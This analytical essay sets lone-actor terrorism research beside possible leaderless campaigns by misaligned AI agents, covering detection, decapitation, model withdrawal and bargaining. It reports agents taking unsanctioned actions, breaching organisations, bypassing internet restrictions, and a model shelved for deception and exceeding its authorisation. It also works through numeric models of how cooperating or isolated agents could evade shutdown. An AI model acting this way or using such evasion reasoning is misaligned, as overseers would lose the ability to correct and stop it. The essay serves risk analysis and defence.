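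Extreme cases also raise the average for all attacks. The attacks of September 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people, which adds about a quarter of a death per incident to an average over 11,235 incidents.

An average is therefore a poor guide to how dangerous a leaderless campaign could become. Suppose that one lone attack in 200 is as deadly as Breivik's. A campaign of 20 attacks would have a 90 per cent chance of including no attack that deadly, and would probably look like a minor problem. A campaign of 500 would have a 92 per cent chance of including at least one. Few human movements produce 500 lone attackers, but a developer may run that many copies of a model in an afternoon. If each copy had even a small chance of doing extreme harm, a short record of minor incidents would be weak evidence that later incidents would also be minor.

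### Deadlier in the United States

Phillips (2015), in *Deadlier in the U.S.?*, compared attacks in 15 developed countries between 1970 and 2010. Attacks by organisations were generally far more lethal than other attacks, but in the United States lone actors were generally deadlier. Phillips argues that strong counterterrorism makes organised attacks especially difficult, which leaves lone actors as the more lethal threat.

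This is plausible, and it fits the argument that pressure on networks pushes militants towards isolation. But the United States differs from other countries in many ways besides the strength of its police and intelligence services. American groups include environmental and animal rights extremists, whose bombings and arson attacks killed nobody between 1995 and 2010. They lower the average for American organisations, regardless of how good the authorities are at stopping attacks.

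The same reasoning could apply to AI. A developer that closely monitors messages between agents might find that its worst incidents all involve single agents. This could happen because the monitoring stops joint plans early, so it would not show that agents are more capable when they work alone.

Turner, Chermak and Freilich (2023), in *An Empirical Examination on the Severity of Lone-Actor Terrorist Attacks*, tried to remove the effect of groups that avoid killing by studying 230 American incidents in which extremists had killed somebody. They compared lone actors with three other kinds of attackers: people acting together without a clear group, members of informal groups, and people directed by a formal organisation. For every death caused by a lone actor, attackers without a clear group caused about 0.4, and those in informal groups or formal organisations caused just over 0.6. Turner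 and colleagues describe most of these differences as marginal.

The gap widened when Turner and colleagues counted injuries as well as deaths. For every person that a lone actor killed or injured, attackers without a clear group killed or injured slightly more than 0.2 and group members about 0.3. The researchers repeated the analysis excluding the September 2001 attacks, the Oklahoma City bombing or both, and lone actors were consistently more lethal. They also adjusted for the number of attackers and several other factors, so these are not ratios of raw totals.

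Restricting the sample to fatal attacks solves one problem but leaves out everyone who tried to kill and failed. Suppose that ten lone actors and ten groups each attempt an attack. Two of the lone actors kill five people each, and six of the groups kill three people each. Lone actors then average more deaths per fatal attack (five to the groups' three), but groups average more deaths per attempt (1.8 to the lone actors' 1.0). Turner and colleagues' result is therefore good evidence of how severe a lone attack is once it has killed someone, but it does not show how much harm to expect from a person who sets out to attack alone.

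### How often lone actors carry out their plans

*An analysis of terrorist attack perpetrators in England and Wales* (Kenyon, Binder and Baker-Beall, 2024) used specialist risk assessments of 143 convicted people sentenced between 1983 and 2021. Of these, 44 had acted alone, 20 in pairs and 79 in groups. According to *Differences between lone, pair and group terror attackers analysed in study* (Jacques, 2024), 30 per cent of the lone actors completed their plans, compared with 40 per cent of those in pairs and 41 per cent of those in groups. The police and security services thwarted most of the plots in all three categories.

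The gap of 11 percentage points between lone actors and groups is weak evidence that their chances of success differ. If both were equally likely to succeed, samples of this size would still produce a gap at least that large over a fifth of the time. The true uncertainty is probably greater, because the study counts each person separately even though the members of a group succeed or fail together. The sample also leaves out attackers who died before they could stand trial, some of whom had completed their plans.

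By contrast, *Who Commits Terrorism Alone?* (Schuurman and Carthy, 2023) reviews evidence that lone actors' plots are more likely to reach the point of an attack, because they tend to be simple and need little preparation. Group plots tend to be more complex and potentially deadlier, but also easier to detect. Lone actors could therefore be more likely to attempt an attack but do less harm on average.

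*Patterns of Lone Actor Terrorism in the United States* (Smith, Roberts and colleagues, 2015) uses federal criminal cases to analyse 264 completed or prevented incidents since 1980. Lone actors made up 6 per cent of the offenders but were responsible for 65 of the incidents, or 25 per cent. These percentages differ partly because five people who carry out one attack together count as five offenders but only one incident, so the gap alone does not show that a person achieves far more alone than in a group.

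There were also very few lone actors. Schuurman and Carthy put the number at 17, an average of nearly four incidents each. As in Spaaij's data, a few persistent offenders could account for most of the incidents.

Smith and colleagues found that lone actors carried out about 2.5 recorded preparatory acts per incident, compared with 8.4 for groups, although they planned for just as long. Lone actors also went more than 1,900 days on average between their first preparatory act and their arrest, compared with 370 days for group members. Because there were so few lone actors, one unusually long career can raise this average considerably, just as one man who stays free for 17 years adds a year to the average of 17 people.

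The same research team later called the link between acting alone and avoiding arrest "spurious", meaning that something else accounted for it (*The Longevity of American Terrorists*, Smith, Gruenewald and colleagues, 2021). When the offenders began may be part of the explanation. Those who began between 1976 and 1982, when the FBI worked under restrictive rules, remained free for an average of 2,230 days, compared with 142 days for those who began under the most recent rules. The true difference is probably smaller, because the data end in 2015 and leave out people who had started recently and were still free.

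The main comparisons differ so much in what they count that they can all be correct.

| Source | Place and period | Cases | Result for lone actors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spaaij | 15 countries, 1968–2010 | Attacks by individuals with no accomplice | 0.62 deaths per attack, against 1.6 for all attacks |
| Phillips | 15 developed countries, 1970–2010 | Terrorist attacks | Generally less deadly than organisations, but deadlier in the US |
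| Turner and colleagues | United States | Only attacks that killed someone | Slightly more deaths, and many more deaths and injuries combined |
| Smith and colleagues | United States, from 1980 | Completed or prevented incidents in federal cases | 6% of offenders, 25% of incidents |
| Kenyon and colleagues, with figures from Jacques | England and Wales, sentenced 1983–2021 | Convicted attackers | 30% completed their plans, against 41% in groups |

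Estimates also depend on who counts as a lone actor. Hewitt, whose earlier figures Spaaij discusses, found that unaffiliated attackers caused 7 per cent of American terrorism deaths between 1955 and 1977 and 26 per cent between 1978 and 1999. But Hewitt counted pairs and trios as unaffiliated, so the later figure includes the deaths from the Oklahoma City bombing. CNA's *Affiliation Instead of Loneness* (2025) observes that social media are increasingly blurring the line between lone actors and groups, since a person can act independently while people in extremist networks encourage him online.

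### Isolation or the people who end up isolated

Even with perfect data, it would be hard to tell how much a lone actor loses by being alone, because people who join groups differ from those who act alone. Schuurman and Carthy compared 45 lone actors with 58 group members in Europe, North America and Australia. They suggest that poor social skills and isolation may keep some lone actors from joining a group. Craciunas and Muro likewise distinguish between people who choose to act alone, to avoid discovery, and people whom no group would accept.

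If groups reject the least capable recruits, lone actors will achieve less on average even if working alone does not hinder them. If the most careful militants choose to work alone, that choice will raise the lone actors' average instead. Researchers can adjust for age, ideology or mental illness, but they cannot observe how the same lone attacker would have done with a group.

A developer can run something close to that experiment with AI agents in a safe setting, by giving copies of one model the same task and letting only some of them communicate. Since the agents are otherwise alike, any difference in the results must come from the communication or from chance.

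### Agents with no known partners

Data on human attackers covers four decades, but the evidence on AI agents is limited to a small number of tests and incidents. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced AI models, recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by agents, all in 10 of 122 runs. The other 112 runs, about 92 per cent, had none.

The 19 actions occurred in only 10 runs, whereas random scattering would have spread them across about 18. This suggests that an agent that has exceeded its instructions once is more likely to do so again, or that some runs put agents in more tempting situations. Either way, the number of affected runs is a better measure of how often agents misbehave than the number of actions. Similarly, a few of the attackers Spaaij studied were responsible for nearly half the incidents.

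One agent submitted malicious code to a software project, but a maintainer, the person who decides which changes the project accepts, rejected it. The code might have gone through if the maintainer had been another agent willing to help. A more capable agent might also have disguised the code well enough not to need an accomplice.

It is doubtful whether all these agents acted alone, because some runs were in contact with each other. Investigators faced the same difficulty after the Madrid bombings, when links to al-Qaeda emerged years later. Operators have a much better chance of settling the question for agents, because they can keep complete records and check them for messages.

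Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, the earliest of them in April (Anadolu Agency, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). A malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems.

The breaches show that agents without known partners can get into real organisations. They are weaker evidence that agents will turn against their developers, because a cybersecurity test may require a model to break into something, and a setup error can direct it at the wrong target. Three breaches also don't show how often an agent would succeed, because that would require counting every occasion when one could have tried.

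It made little practical difference to the organisations whether an agent was misaligned or misdirected. An agent skilled enough to enter a system by mistake could also enter it for an aim of its own. The disclosure is therefore evidence about what a lone agent can do, but it leaves open what the agent would choose to do.

### The cost of working apart

The vulnerability results that Anderson cited come from Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems*. Independent agents found about as many flaws as coordinated ones for the same amount of computing, so the lack of a command reduced their performance very little on this task.

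The result makes sense because searching is easy to divide. Suppose a large program contains 1,000 flaws and each of 100 agents finds two of them. If the agents coordinate perfectly, no two find the same flaw and they find 200 in total. If they search independently and at random, some finds overlap, but they still discover about 181 different flaws. Coordination would therefore let them find only about 10 per cent more flaws, and they would have to use some of their computing effort on messages.

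Shared training might lead agents from the same model to look in the same places, so 100 agents could all find the same two flaws. Anthropic's result suggests that this overlap was modest in its experiment, or that the effort of coordinating cancelled out the benefit. The result could be different with another model or a smaller program.

Lone human attackers are in a similar position when no attack depends on another, so the experiment supports Beam and Garfinkel's view that such a campaign does not need a command structure.

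Working independently caused much more harm when goals conflicted. Anthropic's agents sabotaged one another while converting the same code into different languages. A manager could have ended the conflict by choosing one language, but the agents had no manager.

Human lone actors rarely get in each other's way like this, because they live in different places and may not hear of one another until after an attack. AI agents often work in the same code, files and accounts, so agents with separate aims could interfere with each other more than isolated militants do. That would weaken an uncoordinated campaign, but the sabotage would still damage the owner's code.

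An agent also has to succeed only once to find a flaw, and the discovery stands even if the agent is shut down a minute later. A sustained campaign, such as keeping control of a system, requires the agent to keep succeeding day after day.

Suppose ten agents each control one system, and the defenders have a 20 per cent chance of recovering any given system each day. If the agents are isolated and cannot regain what they lose, the chance that any of them still has control after 30 days is about 1 per cent. Now suppose they cooperate, and any agent still in control can restore all the others by the next day. The defenders must then recover all ten systems on the same day, and their chance of doing so within 30 days is about three in a million.

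Communicating is risky because the defenders might trace the agents' messages and remove them all at once. If the daily chance of this were 5 per cent, the cooperating agents would have about a 21 per cent chance of lasting the month, still far better than the isolated agents' 1 per cent. Isolation becomes the better choice only when the daily chance exceeds about 14 per cent. These numbers are invented to illustrate how working apart could barely reduce the same agents' chance of success on one task but nearly eliminate it on another.

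### A limit that rises with each model

A human lone actor has only one person's skills and time. This limit seems to change slowly. Spaaij found that lone attacks in 15 countries rose from 30 in the 1970s to 73 in the 2000s, but he found no evidence that they were becoming more lethal. New technology can raise the limit, as Craciunas and Muro point out, and Breivik showed that one person can do far more harm than the average lone actor. But human intelligence and the time each person has did not increase between 1970 and 2010.

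The limit on what an AI agent can do alone has risen quickly. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model completes in half of its attempts. Length is measured by how long a skilled person would need, not how long the model takes.

| Model | Date | Time horizon at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Released March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| GPT-5 | Released August 2025 | About 3.5 hours |
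| Claude Opus 4.6 | Released February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Evaluated March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The figures for GPT-4 and GPT-5 come from *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026), and a later correction reduced the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the table cannot show how far the limit has risen since. The UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic estimate a doubling time of about four months.

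Sixteen hours is two working days, far less than the months or years that some human attackers spend preparing. At a 50 per cent success rate, an agent that had to complete ten such tasks in a row, with one attempt at each, would succeed about once in a thousand tries. With up to five independent attempts at each task, it would complete all ten about 73 per cent of the time. How much a lone agent can achieve therefore depends heavily on whether its failures alert anyone.

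If the horizon kept doubling every four months from 16 hours in March 2026, it would reach a month of human work in spring 2027 and a year of work in mid-2028. Nobody knows whether the trend will last that long, and success on test tasks may not carry over to situations where people are trying to stop the agent. But isolated militants are held back partly by the lack of other people's skill and labour, and a more capable model could supply more of both by itself. The finding that lone attackers usually achieve little comes from four decades in which human abilities barely changed, whereas a similar finding about the AI agents of 2026 could be out of date within a year.

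## Infiltration, loss of leaders and shutdown

Militants who act alone have no comrades to inform on them and no leader whose capture would stop the rest. How much this protects them depends on how the police find lone actors and how much losing a leader harms an organisation. With AIs it also depends on who holds the weights, because a developer can examine and switch off its own models in ways that no government can with people.

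### What friends and relatives knew

Most lone actors tell somebody about their views or plans. *Bombing Alone* (Gill, Horgan and Deckert, 2014) examined 119 people who had carried out or planned terrorism alone. Other people knew of the offender's grievance in 82 per cent of cases and of his commitment to an extremist ideology in 79 per cent. In 64 per cent, friends or relatives knew that he intended to commit terrorism, and in 58 per cent somebody knew details of his preparations. The attacks were rarely sudden or impulsive, so those who knew usually had time to act.

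Schuurman, Bakker and colleagues (2018), in *Lone Actor Terrorist Attack Planning and Preparation*, found a similar pattern among 55 lone actors. Eighty-six per cent had told others about their extremist convictions, usually months or even years before the attack and often before they began any other preparation. The researchers describe most lone actors as poor at keeping secrets. They also question the term "lone actor", because most of these people had social ties that helped them form their intentions and stick to them.

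Both studies relied heavily on public sources, which might over-represent talkative attackers because their stories make better news. But *What Do Closed Source Data Tell Us About Lone Actor Terrorist Behavior?* uses non-public information on British cases and reports that the vast majority showed signs of a grievance, growing intent, increasing capability and planning before their attack or arrest.

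The lowest estimate comes from RUSI (2016), a British defence and security think tank. It found that 46 per cent of lone actors had revealed their extreme views or intentions, deliberately or not. The rate was similar for religious and right-wing attackers, but they told different people. Friends and family received 45 per cent of the disclosures by religious attackers but only 18 per cent of those by right-wing attackers. A campaign to encourage worried relatives to call the police would therefore miss most disclosures by right-wing attackers.

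Several things could explain the gap between 46 and 86 per cent. Researchers will get too low a figure if they assume that an attacker told nobody whenever press reports don't mention a disclosure. If a sample includes many people whom the police caught before they attacked, the figure may be too high for lone actors in general, because talking is one of the main ways to get caught. Relatives may also reinterpret old remarks once they know what happened.

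### Why so many still escape notice

These findings seem to conflict with evidence from American federal cases, in which Smith and colleagues found that lone actors remained free longer than group members. The same team later doubted that acting alone was the cause.

The two findings are compatible, because a relative who knows of a plan may never report it. John Horgan, who co-wrote *Bombing Alone*, told the US National Institute of Justice that this "bystander effect" is a major problem. Suppose each person who hears of a plan has a 10 per cent chance of telling the police. If a lone actor tells two people, there is an 81 per cent chance that neither reports him. If five members of a group each tell two outsiders, the chance that all ten keep quiet is only 35 per cent, and any of the five members could also inform. A lone actor who tells others about his plan can therefore still be harder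 to catch than a group.

Remarks about beliefs are also too common to be much use alone. *The Base Rate Study* compared lone-actor terrorists with a sample of the general population, and found that 23.3 per cent of the general sample knew of someone else's grievances and 22.6 per cent knew of someone's extremist ideology. At the second rate, more than 11 million people in a country of 50 million adults would have somebody to report, and nearly all of those reported would never hurt anyone. Knowledge of a definite plan is much more useful, but fewer lone actors reveal one, and some reveal it too late. *The Tree of Life Synagogue Attack* (Amman, Kupper and Meloy, 2026) found that the perpetrator of the deadliest attack on Jews in American history showed 72 per cent of the warning signs on a standard checklist, but announced his intention only about a minute beforehand.

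The police can sometimes infiltrate a campaign that has no organisation by posing as the contact that a lone actor lacks. Between 2014 and 2019, at least three Americans who believed they were dealing with Islamic State officials were talking to undercover FBI agents. Other lone actors inspired by Islamic State tended to express general support in public but discuss their plans with people they took for fellow sympathisers. An undercover agent can exploit this only if the attacker wants contact with others. Informants and intercepted messages are better suited to catching groups, according to an article from the LSE.

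Many lone actors want contact with others. *Scattered Attacks*, which draws on a dataset of lone actors and several detailed case studies, reports that many had direct personal ties to radical networks. These ties give the police more ways to find an attacker than Beam's doctrine would allow. They also suggest that few people manage the isolation he recommended.

### Kaczynski and the Family

Theodore Kaczynski, the American mathematician whom the press called the Unabomber, came much closer to Beam's ideal. Between 1978 and 1995 he killed three people and injured 23, and for most of that time he lived alone in a cabin in Montana. The FBI mounted one of its longest and most expensive investigations, but nobody had helped him, so it had no accomplice to recruit as an informant. In September 1995 the *Washington Post* published his long essay against industrial society, which he had demanded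 in exchange for ending his attacks. His sister-in-law suspected that he had written it. His brother David then recognised ideas and phrases from family letters and approached the FBI, which arrested Kaczynski in April 1996.

Kaczynski's isolation protected him for 17 years, until he sought publicity. Leaderless campaigns depend on publicity, but it can also expose the people who seek it. Kaczynski is a poor guide to lone actors in general, however. Horgan calls the image of a man alone in the woods "an old characterization".

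The Family, the cell responsible for more than 20 of the Earth Liberation Front's attacks, had a different weakness, which was that its members could inform on one another. They carried out their last attack in 2001, and for several years investigators could not prove who they were. In 2004 the FBI combined several inquiries into Operation Backfire. A former member agreed to cooperate and secretly recorded conversations with old comrades. The arrests began in December 2005, and in January 2006 prosecutors announced charges against eleven people, several of whom also agreed to cooperate.

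One informer had exposed most of the cell, as Beam feared would happen in a hierarchy. But the members could not name sympathisers they had never met, so the damage was largely limited to the cell. The prosecutions came too late to interrupt the Family's own attacks, so they cannot directly explain why attacks by environmental and animal rights extremists fell sharply in 2006, as Chermak and colleagues reported, although they may have frightened other people into stopping.

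In both cases, somebody close to the attackers identified them. Attackers without an organisation still have family and friends, and members of a cell still know one another's secrets after it breaks up.

### Does removing a leader work?

A leaderless campaign should also be safe from decapitation, the killing or capture of leaders to weaken or end a group. This is a major advantage only if decapitation usually works, and the three best-known studies disagree on whether it does.

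Jordan (2009), in *When Heads Roll*, examined 298 occasions between 1945 and 2004 on which a militant organisation lost a leader. She counted the removal as a success if the group was then inactive for two years, and compared the results with how often groups collapse without losing a leader. Losing a leader did not make collapse more likely. Larger, older, religious and separatist groups were more likely to survive if they lost a leader than if they did not.

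Price (2012), in *Targeting Top Terrorists*, followed 207 groups between 1970 and 2008 to measure how losing a leader affected a group's chance of ending at any later time. A group that lost its leader in its first year was more than eight times as likely to end as one that had not. The effect fell by half over the first ten years and may have disappeared after about twenty.

In *Does Decapitation Work?*, Johnston (2012) studied insurgencies rather than terrorist groups. He compared 118 successful and failed attempts to remove a leader, drawn from 90 campaigns between 1975 and 2003. After a successful attempt, the campaign was more likely to end quickly, the government more likely to win, and insurgent attacks more likely to decrease.

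Part of the disagreement comes from how long each researcher allowed for a leader's removal to take effect. If a group declines slowly and dissolves five years after losing its leader, the removal counts as a failure under Jordan's two-year test, but Price's method can still detect its effect.

The choice of comparison matters even more. Governments work hardest against groups that are already strong and likely to last, and a group that lasts for decades has more time to lose a leader. Suppose there are 100 strong groups and 100 weak ones. If no leaders were removed, 30 per cent of the strong groups and 80 per cent of the weak ones would collapse. Removing a group's leader raises its chance of collapse by ten percentage points. If governments remove the leaders of 80 strong groups and 20 weak ones, the results are as follows.

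| | Leader removed | Leader not removed |
|---|---|---|
| Strong groups that collapse | 32 of 80 (40%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| Weak groups that collapse | 18 of 20 (90%) | 64 of 80 (80%) |
| All groups that collapse | 50 of 100 (50%) | 70 of 100 (70%) |

Decapitation helps against both kinds of group, but the bottom row makes it look harmful. Jordan's breakdown by age, size and type deals with part of this problem. Johnston's design deals with more of it, because the government had chosen to attack the leader in every case, and success is partly luck. But a government that knows enough about a group to find its leader probably has other advantages over the group, which would make decapitation look more effective than it is.

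Jordan and Price agree that old groups survive the loss of a leader better than young ones. The most reasonable reading of the three studies is that removing a leader can seriously damage a young organisation, but a government should not expect it to destroy an established one.

These studies cover only groups that had a leader to lose, so they cannot test a leaderless campaign. They do suggest that immunity to decapitation is a smaller advantage than it seems. If losing a leader cripples a group, the leader must have been doing something valuable, which a leaderless campaign lacks from the start. If the loss makes little difference, the campaign gains little from being immune to it. A leaderless campaign does avoid the shock of a sudden loss and the quarrel over succession, which may be what destroys some young groups.

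Removing a single leader is likely to achieve less against AI agents than against militants, because the agents could probably replace it more easily. Price argues that secrecy and violence make succession difficult in terrorist groups, where much may depend on one person's authority and knowledge. If an operator shuts down a model instance that is directing others, any other instance has the same abilities and can continue from whatever records remain, much as one agent took over from the message board's founder during the attack on Hugging Face.

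### One set of weights behind every instance

A developer can withdraw the model that all the agents run on. This is the closest counterpart to decapitation in a leaderless campaign of AIs, but it is much stronger than removing a coordinator because it stops the followers too.

Catching a single agent may be enough to justify withdrawing a model. A human informant can reveal only what he has seen or heard, so he cannot tell the police what a stranger in another city will do after reading the same tract. But every instance of a model has the same weights. A developer that catches one instance misbehaving can therefore learn how other instances behave, even if they have never communicated, by repeatedly placing new instances in the same situation and counting how many do the same.

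This undermines the main benefit of isolation. In the earlier example of two hundred agents, catching one exposed the others only if they were in contact. Suppose instead that the agents are isolated, but the developer hosts them all and withdraws the model as soon as it catches one. With a 1 per cent chance of catching each agent, the developer has an 87 per cent chance of stopping them all, the same as if they had been in contact.

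A developer can still learn only a limited amount this way. Researchers cannot yet reliably read a model's aims from its weights, so they have to observe its behaviour, and the same weights can produce different behaviour in different situations. If the developer misidentifies what triggers the bad behaviour, the other copies will wrongly appear safe in its tests. The developer also cannot learn from the weights where a stolen copy is running or what a particular agent did last week, whereas a human informant with the right contacts might know such things about his comrades.

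### OpenAI's pauses and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI has shown how quickly a developer can halt its own systems. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that in August 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, the company announced it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past a restriction on its internet access. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), OpenAI stopped that run and then said it would pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, as well as their use with tools. One agent's conduct thus led to restrictions on a whole class of models, including instances that had done nothing wrong, whereas police could not respond to a lone attacker by detaining everyone who shared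 his outlook.

On 28 September OpenAI said it would not release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that internal tests found the model more deceptive than its predecessor, and that in some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its permitted tasks without checking first. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and reporting its work to the user.

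Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, describes the decision as a cancellation, while Rai writes that OpenAI shelved the release. A shelved model's weights still exist, so OpenAI could correct the model and release it later. Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*, a Romanian report based on Reuters, adds that OpenAI confirmed the decision but gave no new date. No release announcement had appeared by early October.

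These were easy cases for central control because OpenAI held the weights and nobody outside the company depended on GPT-6.1 Astra. Customers also kept access to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had begun to offer only a few weeks earlier. The pauses and the shelving show that a developer can stop a model while it is still in the laboratory, and will sometimes accept a commercial loss to do so. They are weak evidence of whether it would switch off a product that millions of people were using.

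At the beginning of 2026, the leading companies could probably have shut down an unauthorised deployment by their own agents with a determined effort. METR assessed agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and its *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that the agents could not have made such a deployment robust against a high-priority effort by the company to shut it down. That conclusion may already be out of date, because the assessment ended before the attack on Hugging Face and the launch of GPT-6 Astra, and METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) warned that such deployments would probably become substantially more robust in the following months.

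### Copies that the developer cannot withdraw

A developer can switch off only the instances that run on computers it controls, not copies run elsewhere from published or stolen weights.

The developer keeps part of its advantage in both cases, because it still has the original weights and can study how the missing copies are likely to behave. It can warn others what to expect, even if it cannot stop the copies itself. These warnings become less useful if the new holders train the model further, since their versions may gradually behave less like the original.

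Another difficulty arises when several developers have similar models. Suppose the two hundred agents are divided equally among four companies' models, and each company withdraws its model only if it catches one of its own fifty agents. If each agent still has a 1 per cent chance of being caught, a company has about a 39 per cent chance of catching at least one, and the chance that all four do so is only about 2 per cent. Dividing the agents among companies therefore restores much of the protection that isolation gave, even though each agent is as likely to be caught as before.

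Companies could recover most of this loss by sharing what they find. If one company's discovery led all four to test for the same fault and withdraw their models, the chance of stopping every agent would be 87 per cent again. But a fault may appear in only some of the models, and a company may doubt a rival's warning, particularly if its own model passes the tests. If only one company withdraws its model, its customers may move their work to a competitor's model that has the same fault.

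Withdrawing a model also becomes harder as people come to rely on it. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it introduced GPT-5, and restored it for paying customers within days because users complained. Those customers could have used GPT-5 instead, but a hospital or payment company that had built its daily work around a model might have no replacement ready, and a sudden withdrawal could itself do harm.

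Suppose withdrawing a model for a week would cost its users and developer $1 billion, while a real fault would cause $20 billion of damage. On these figures alone, withdrawal is worthwhile only if the chance that the fault is real exceeds 5 per cent. If withdrawal cost $5 billion, the threshold would be 25 per cent. A developer might therefore be right to ignore an ambiguous warning about a widely used model, even if the same warning would have justified stopping the model in the laboratory. This is a reason to look for faults before release, when stopping a model is cheap.

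### Three extreme options

If copies had spread around the world and threatened people on a huge scale, governments might consider much more drastic action. Vermeer (2025) assessed three such measures for RAND in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*. He chose options that could have a worldwide effect and that the United States might be able to carry out quickly and alone. He left out more local steps, such as cutting the power to a data centre, and attempts to deter or persuade the AI.

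The most destructive option is to detonate nuclear weapons high above the Earth so that their electromagnetic pulses damage the electronics the AI runs on. Vermeer estimates that 50 to 100 detonations would expose the whole contiguous United States to a strong pulse, and that about 150 would cover a tenth of the world's land. Even then the effect is uncertain, because buildings shield the equipment inside them and nobody can test the method realistically without using it. The pulses might do more damage to people's electricity supply than to the AI, which could recover from backups. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the detonations for a first strike and retaliate. Vermeer doubts that the option is viable, and thinks that authorities who can identify particular targets will have less harmful ways to deal with them.

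The purpose of shutting down the internet would be to stop the AI from spreading and its copies from coordinating. Vermeer considers disrupting the system that directs traffic between networks, disabling the directory that turns website names into numerical addresses, and physically disconnecting the main exchange points and undersea cables. The directory may be the most practical target for the United States, because nine of the twelve organisations that run its central servers are headquartered there. But a capable AI could use the numerical addresses directly, since the names exist largely for human convenience. Physical disconnection would be difficult because there are more than 1,500 exchange points, over 600 active or planned cables, and many private and satellite links. A shutdown would also seriously disrupt finance, public safety and other essential services. It would only contain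 the AI, and people would then have to organise its removal without the internet.

The last option is to send other AI programs after the rogue AI. One kind, which Vermeer calls "digital vermin", would copy itself widely and use up the computing power the rogue AI needs. A "hunter/killer AI" would find the rogue AI's copies and delete them. Such a program might need as much independence as its opponent to win, which would make it harder for people to control. But its operators could give it entire data centres, which might be an important advantage over a rogue AI that has to take computing power wherever it can. Vermeer thinks these programs are more likely to work than the other options, but regards them as highly speculative.

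He concludes that existing tools are unlikely to provide a reliable solution, that governments should plan and coordinate before a crisis, and that preventing a crisis is especially important because governments may be unable to end one. His assessment applies only to an AI that has already spread worldwide and poses a catastrophic threat, so it doesn't imply that a company would struggle to switch off a misbehaving model in its own data centre.

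The options would also work differently against copies that had no shared command. An internet shutdown is partly meant to break the links between copies. That would not affect copies that never used such links, though they would still find it harder to spread or to reach distant systems. The officials trying to stop them would lose their own links too. A hunter program could not follow messages from one copy to the next, so it would have to find each one separately, like the police facing Beam's thousand cells. Unlike the police, it could look for the same weights in every unaltered copy.

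## Bargaining when nobody is in command

Shutting down every copy of a misaligned AI may be impossible, just as a government may be unable to catch every militant. Governments in that position have sometimes settled with their opponents' leaders instead. A leader can state what the group wants, accept terms on its behalf, and make its members keep to them. A leaderless campaign has nobody to do this, which is why Garfinkel thought that an ideology could not negotiate.

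### How terrorist groups end

Jones and Libicki (2008), in *How Terrorist Groups End*, studied 648 groups that existed at some time between 1968 and 2006. Of these, 268 ended, 136 splintered and 244 remained active. According to Jones and Libicki, 43 per cent of the groups that ended reached a peaceful accommodation with their government, 40 per cent ended because police or intelligence agencies arrested or killed key members, 10 per cent because they won, and 7 per cent because of military force.

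The 43 per cent is about 115 groups, or 18 per cent of all those in the study, so it does not mean that nearly half of terrorist groups eventually settle. The figures are also a poor guide to leaderless campaigns. The two most common outcomes, joining the political process and losing key members, account for 83 per cent of endings, and both require an organisation.

In *How Terrorism Ends* (2009), the political scientist Audrey Kurth Cronin was cautious about negotiation. Fewer than one in five groups had negotiated. Talks seldom collapsed outright, but they often dragged on while violence continued at a lower level. She considered talks more promising when both sides had reached a stalemate, the group was not splintering and its leaders could control their followers.

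### Attacks after an agreement

Even a strong leader may be unable to deliver peace, because extremists can attack to wreck an agreement. Kydd and Walter (2002) argue in *Sabotaging the Peace* that such violence exploits mistrust between the moderates on each side. After an attack, the government has to judge whether the leader it is dealing with could not prevent it or did not try.

Suppose the government is 70 per cent confident that a leader is sincere. He has firm control of his movement, so the chance of an attack is only 10 per cent if he is sincere, but 60 per cent if he is not. After one attack, the government's confidence should fall to 28 per cent. If his control is so weak that the chance of an attack is 50 per cent even when he is sincere, the government's confidence should fall only to 66 per cent. An attack therefore damages trust in a leader more when he seems to be in control,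 although such a leader is also the most able to enforce a settlement.

Attempts to wreck an agreement can also fail. The Good Friday Agreement of April 1998 survived the Omagh bombing that August, which killed 29 people and was the deadliest single attack of the conflict in Northern Ireland. The bombers belonged to the Real IRA, which had split from the IRA over the peace process.

A settlement can also increase violence by changing who remains in the group. Political scientists have modelled cases in which moderates accept a government's terms and leave, and the extremists they used to restrain take control. The government may still gain, because the former militants can help it against those who remain. It also has a reason to keep its promises to them as long as it needs their help.

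In a leaderless campaign, moderates have no control over extremists, so the extremists are no less restrained when the moderates leave. But the people who remain are the least likely to accept any offer.

### Offers that one person can accept

A government can bypass leaders by making a public offer that each militant may accept alone. Italy did this with members of the Red Brigades, the left-wing group that kidnapped and murdered the former prime minister Aldo Moro in 1978. Laws passed in 1980 and 1982 reduced the sentences of militants who broke with the group and helped the authorities. Patrizio Peci, who had led its Turin branch, began cooperating after his arrest in 1980, and his information led to many more arrests. The Red Brigades murdered his brother in 1981.

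The offer was attractive because prisoners otherwise faced very long sentences, and it was credible because courts applied it. It also rewarded people for what they knew, and some of those who had done the most harm knew the most. Marco Barbone, who had murdered the journalist Walter Tobagi in 1980 as a member of another left-wing group, left prison in 1983.

A militant who has always acted alone has no accomplices to name. Another Italian law, passed in 1987, would suit him better because it reduced the sentences of prisoners who admitted their own acts and renounced violence, even if they refused to inform on others. But the government gains less from such an offer, and it can't easily tell whether someone who worked alone has really stopped.

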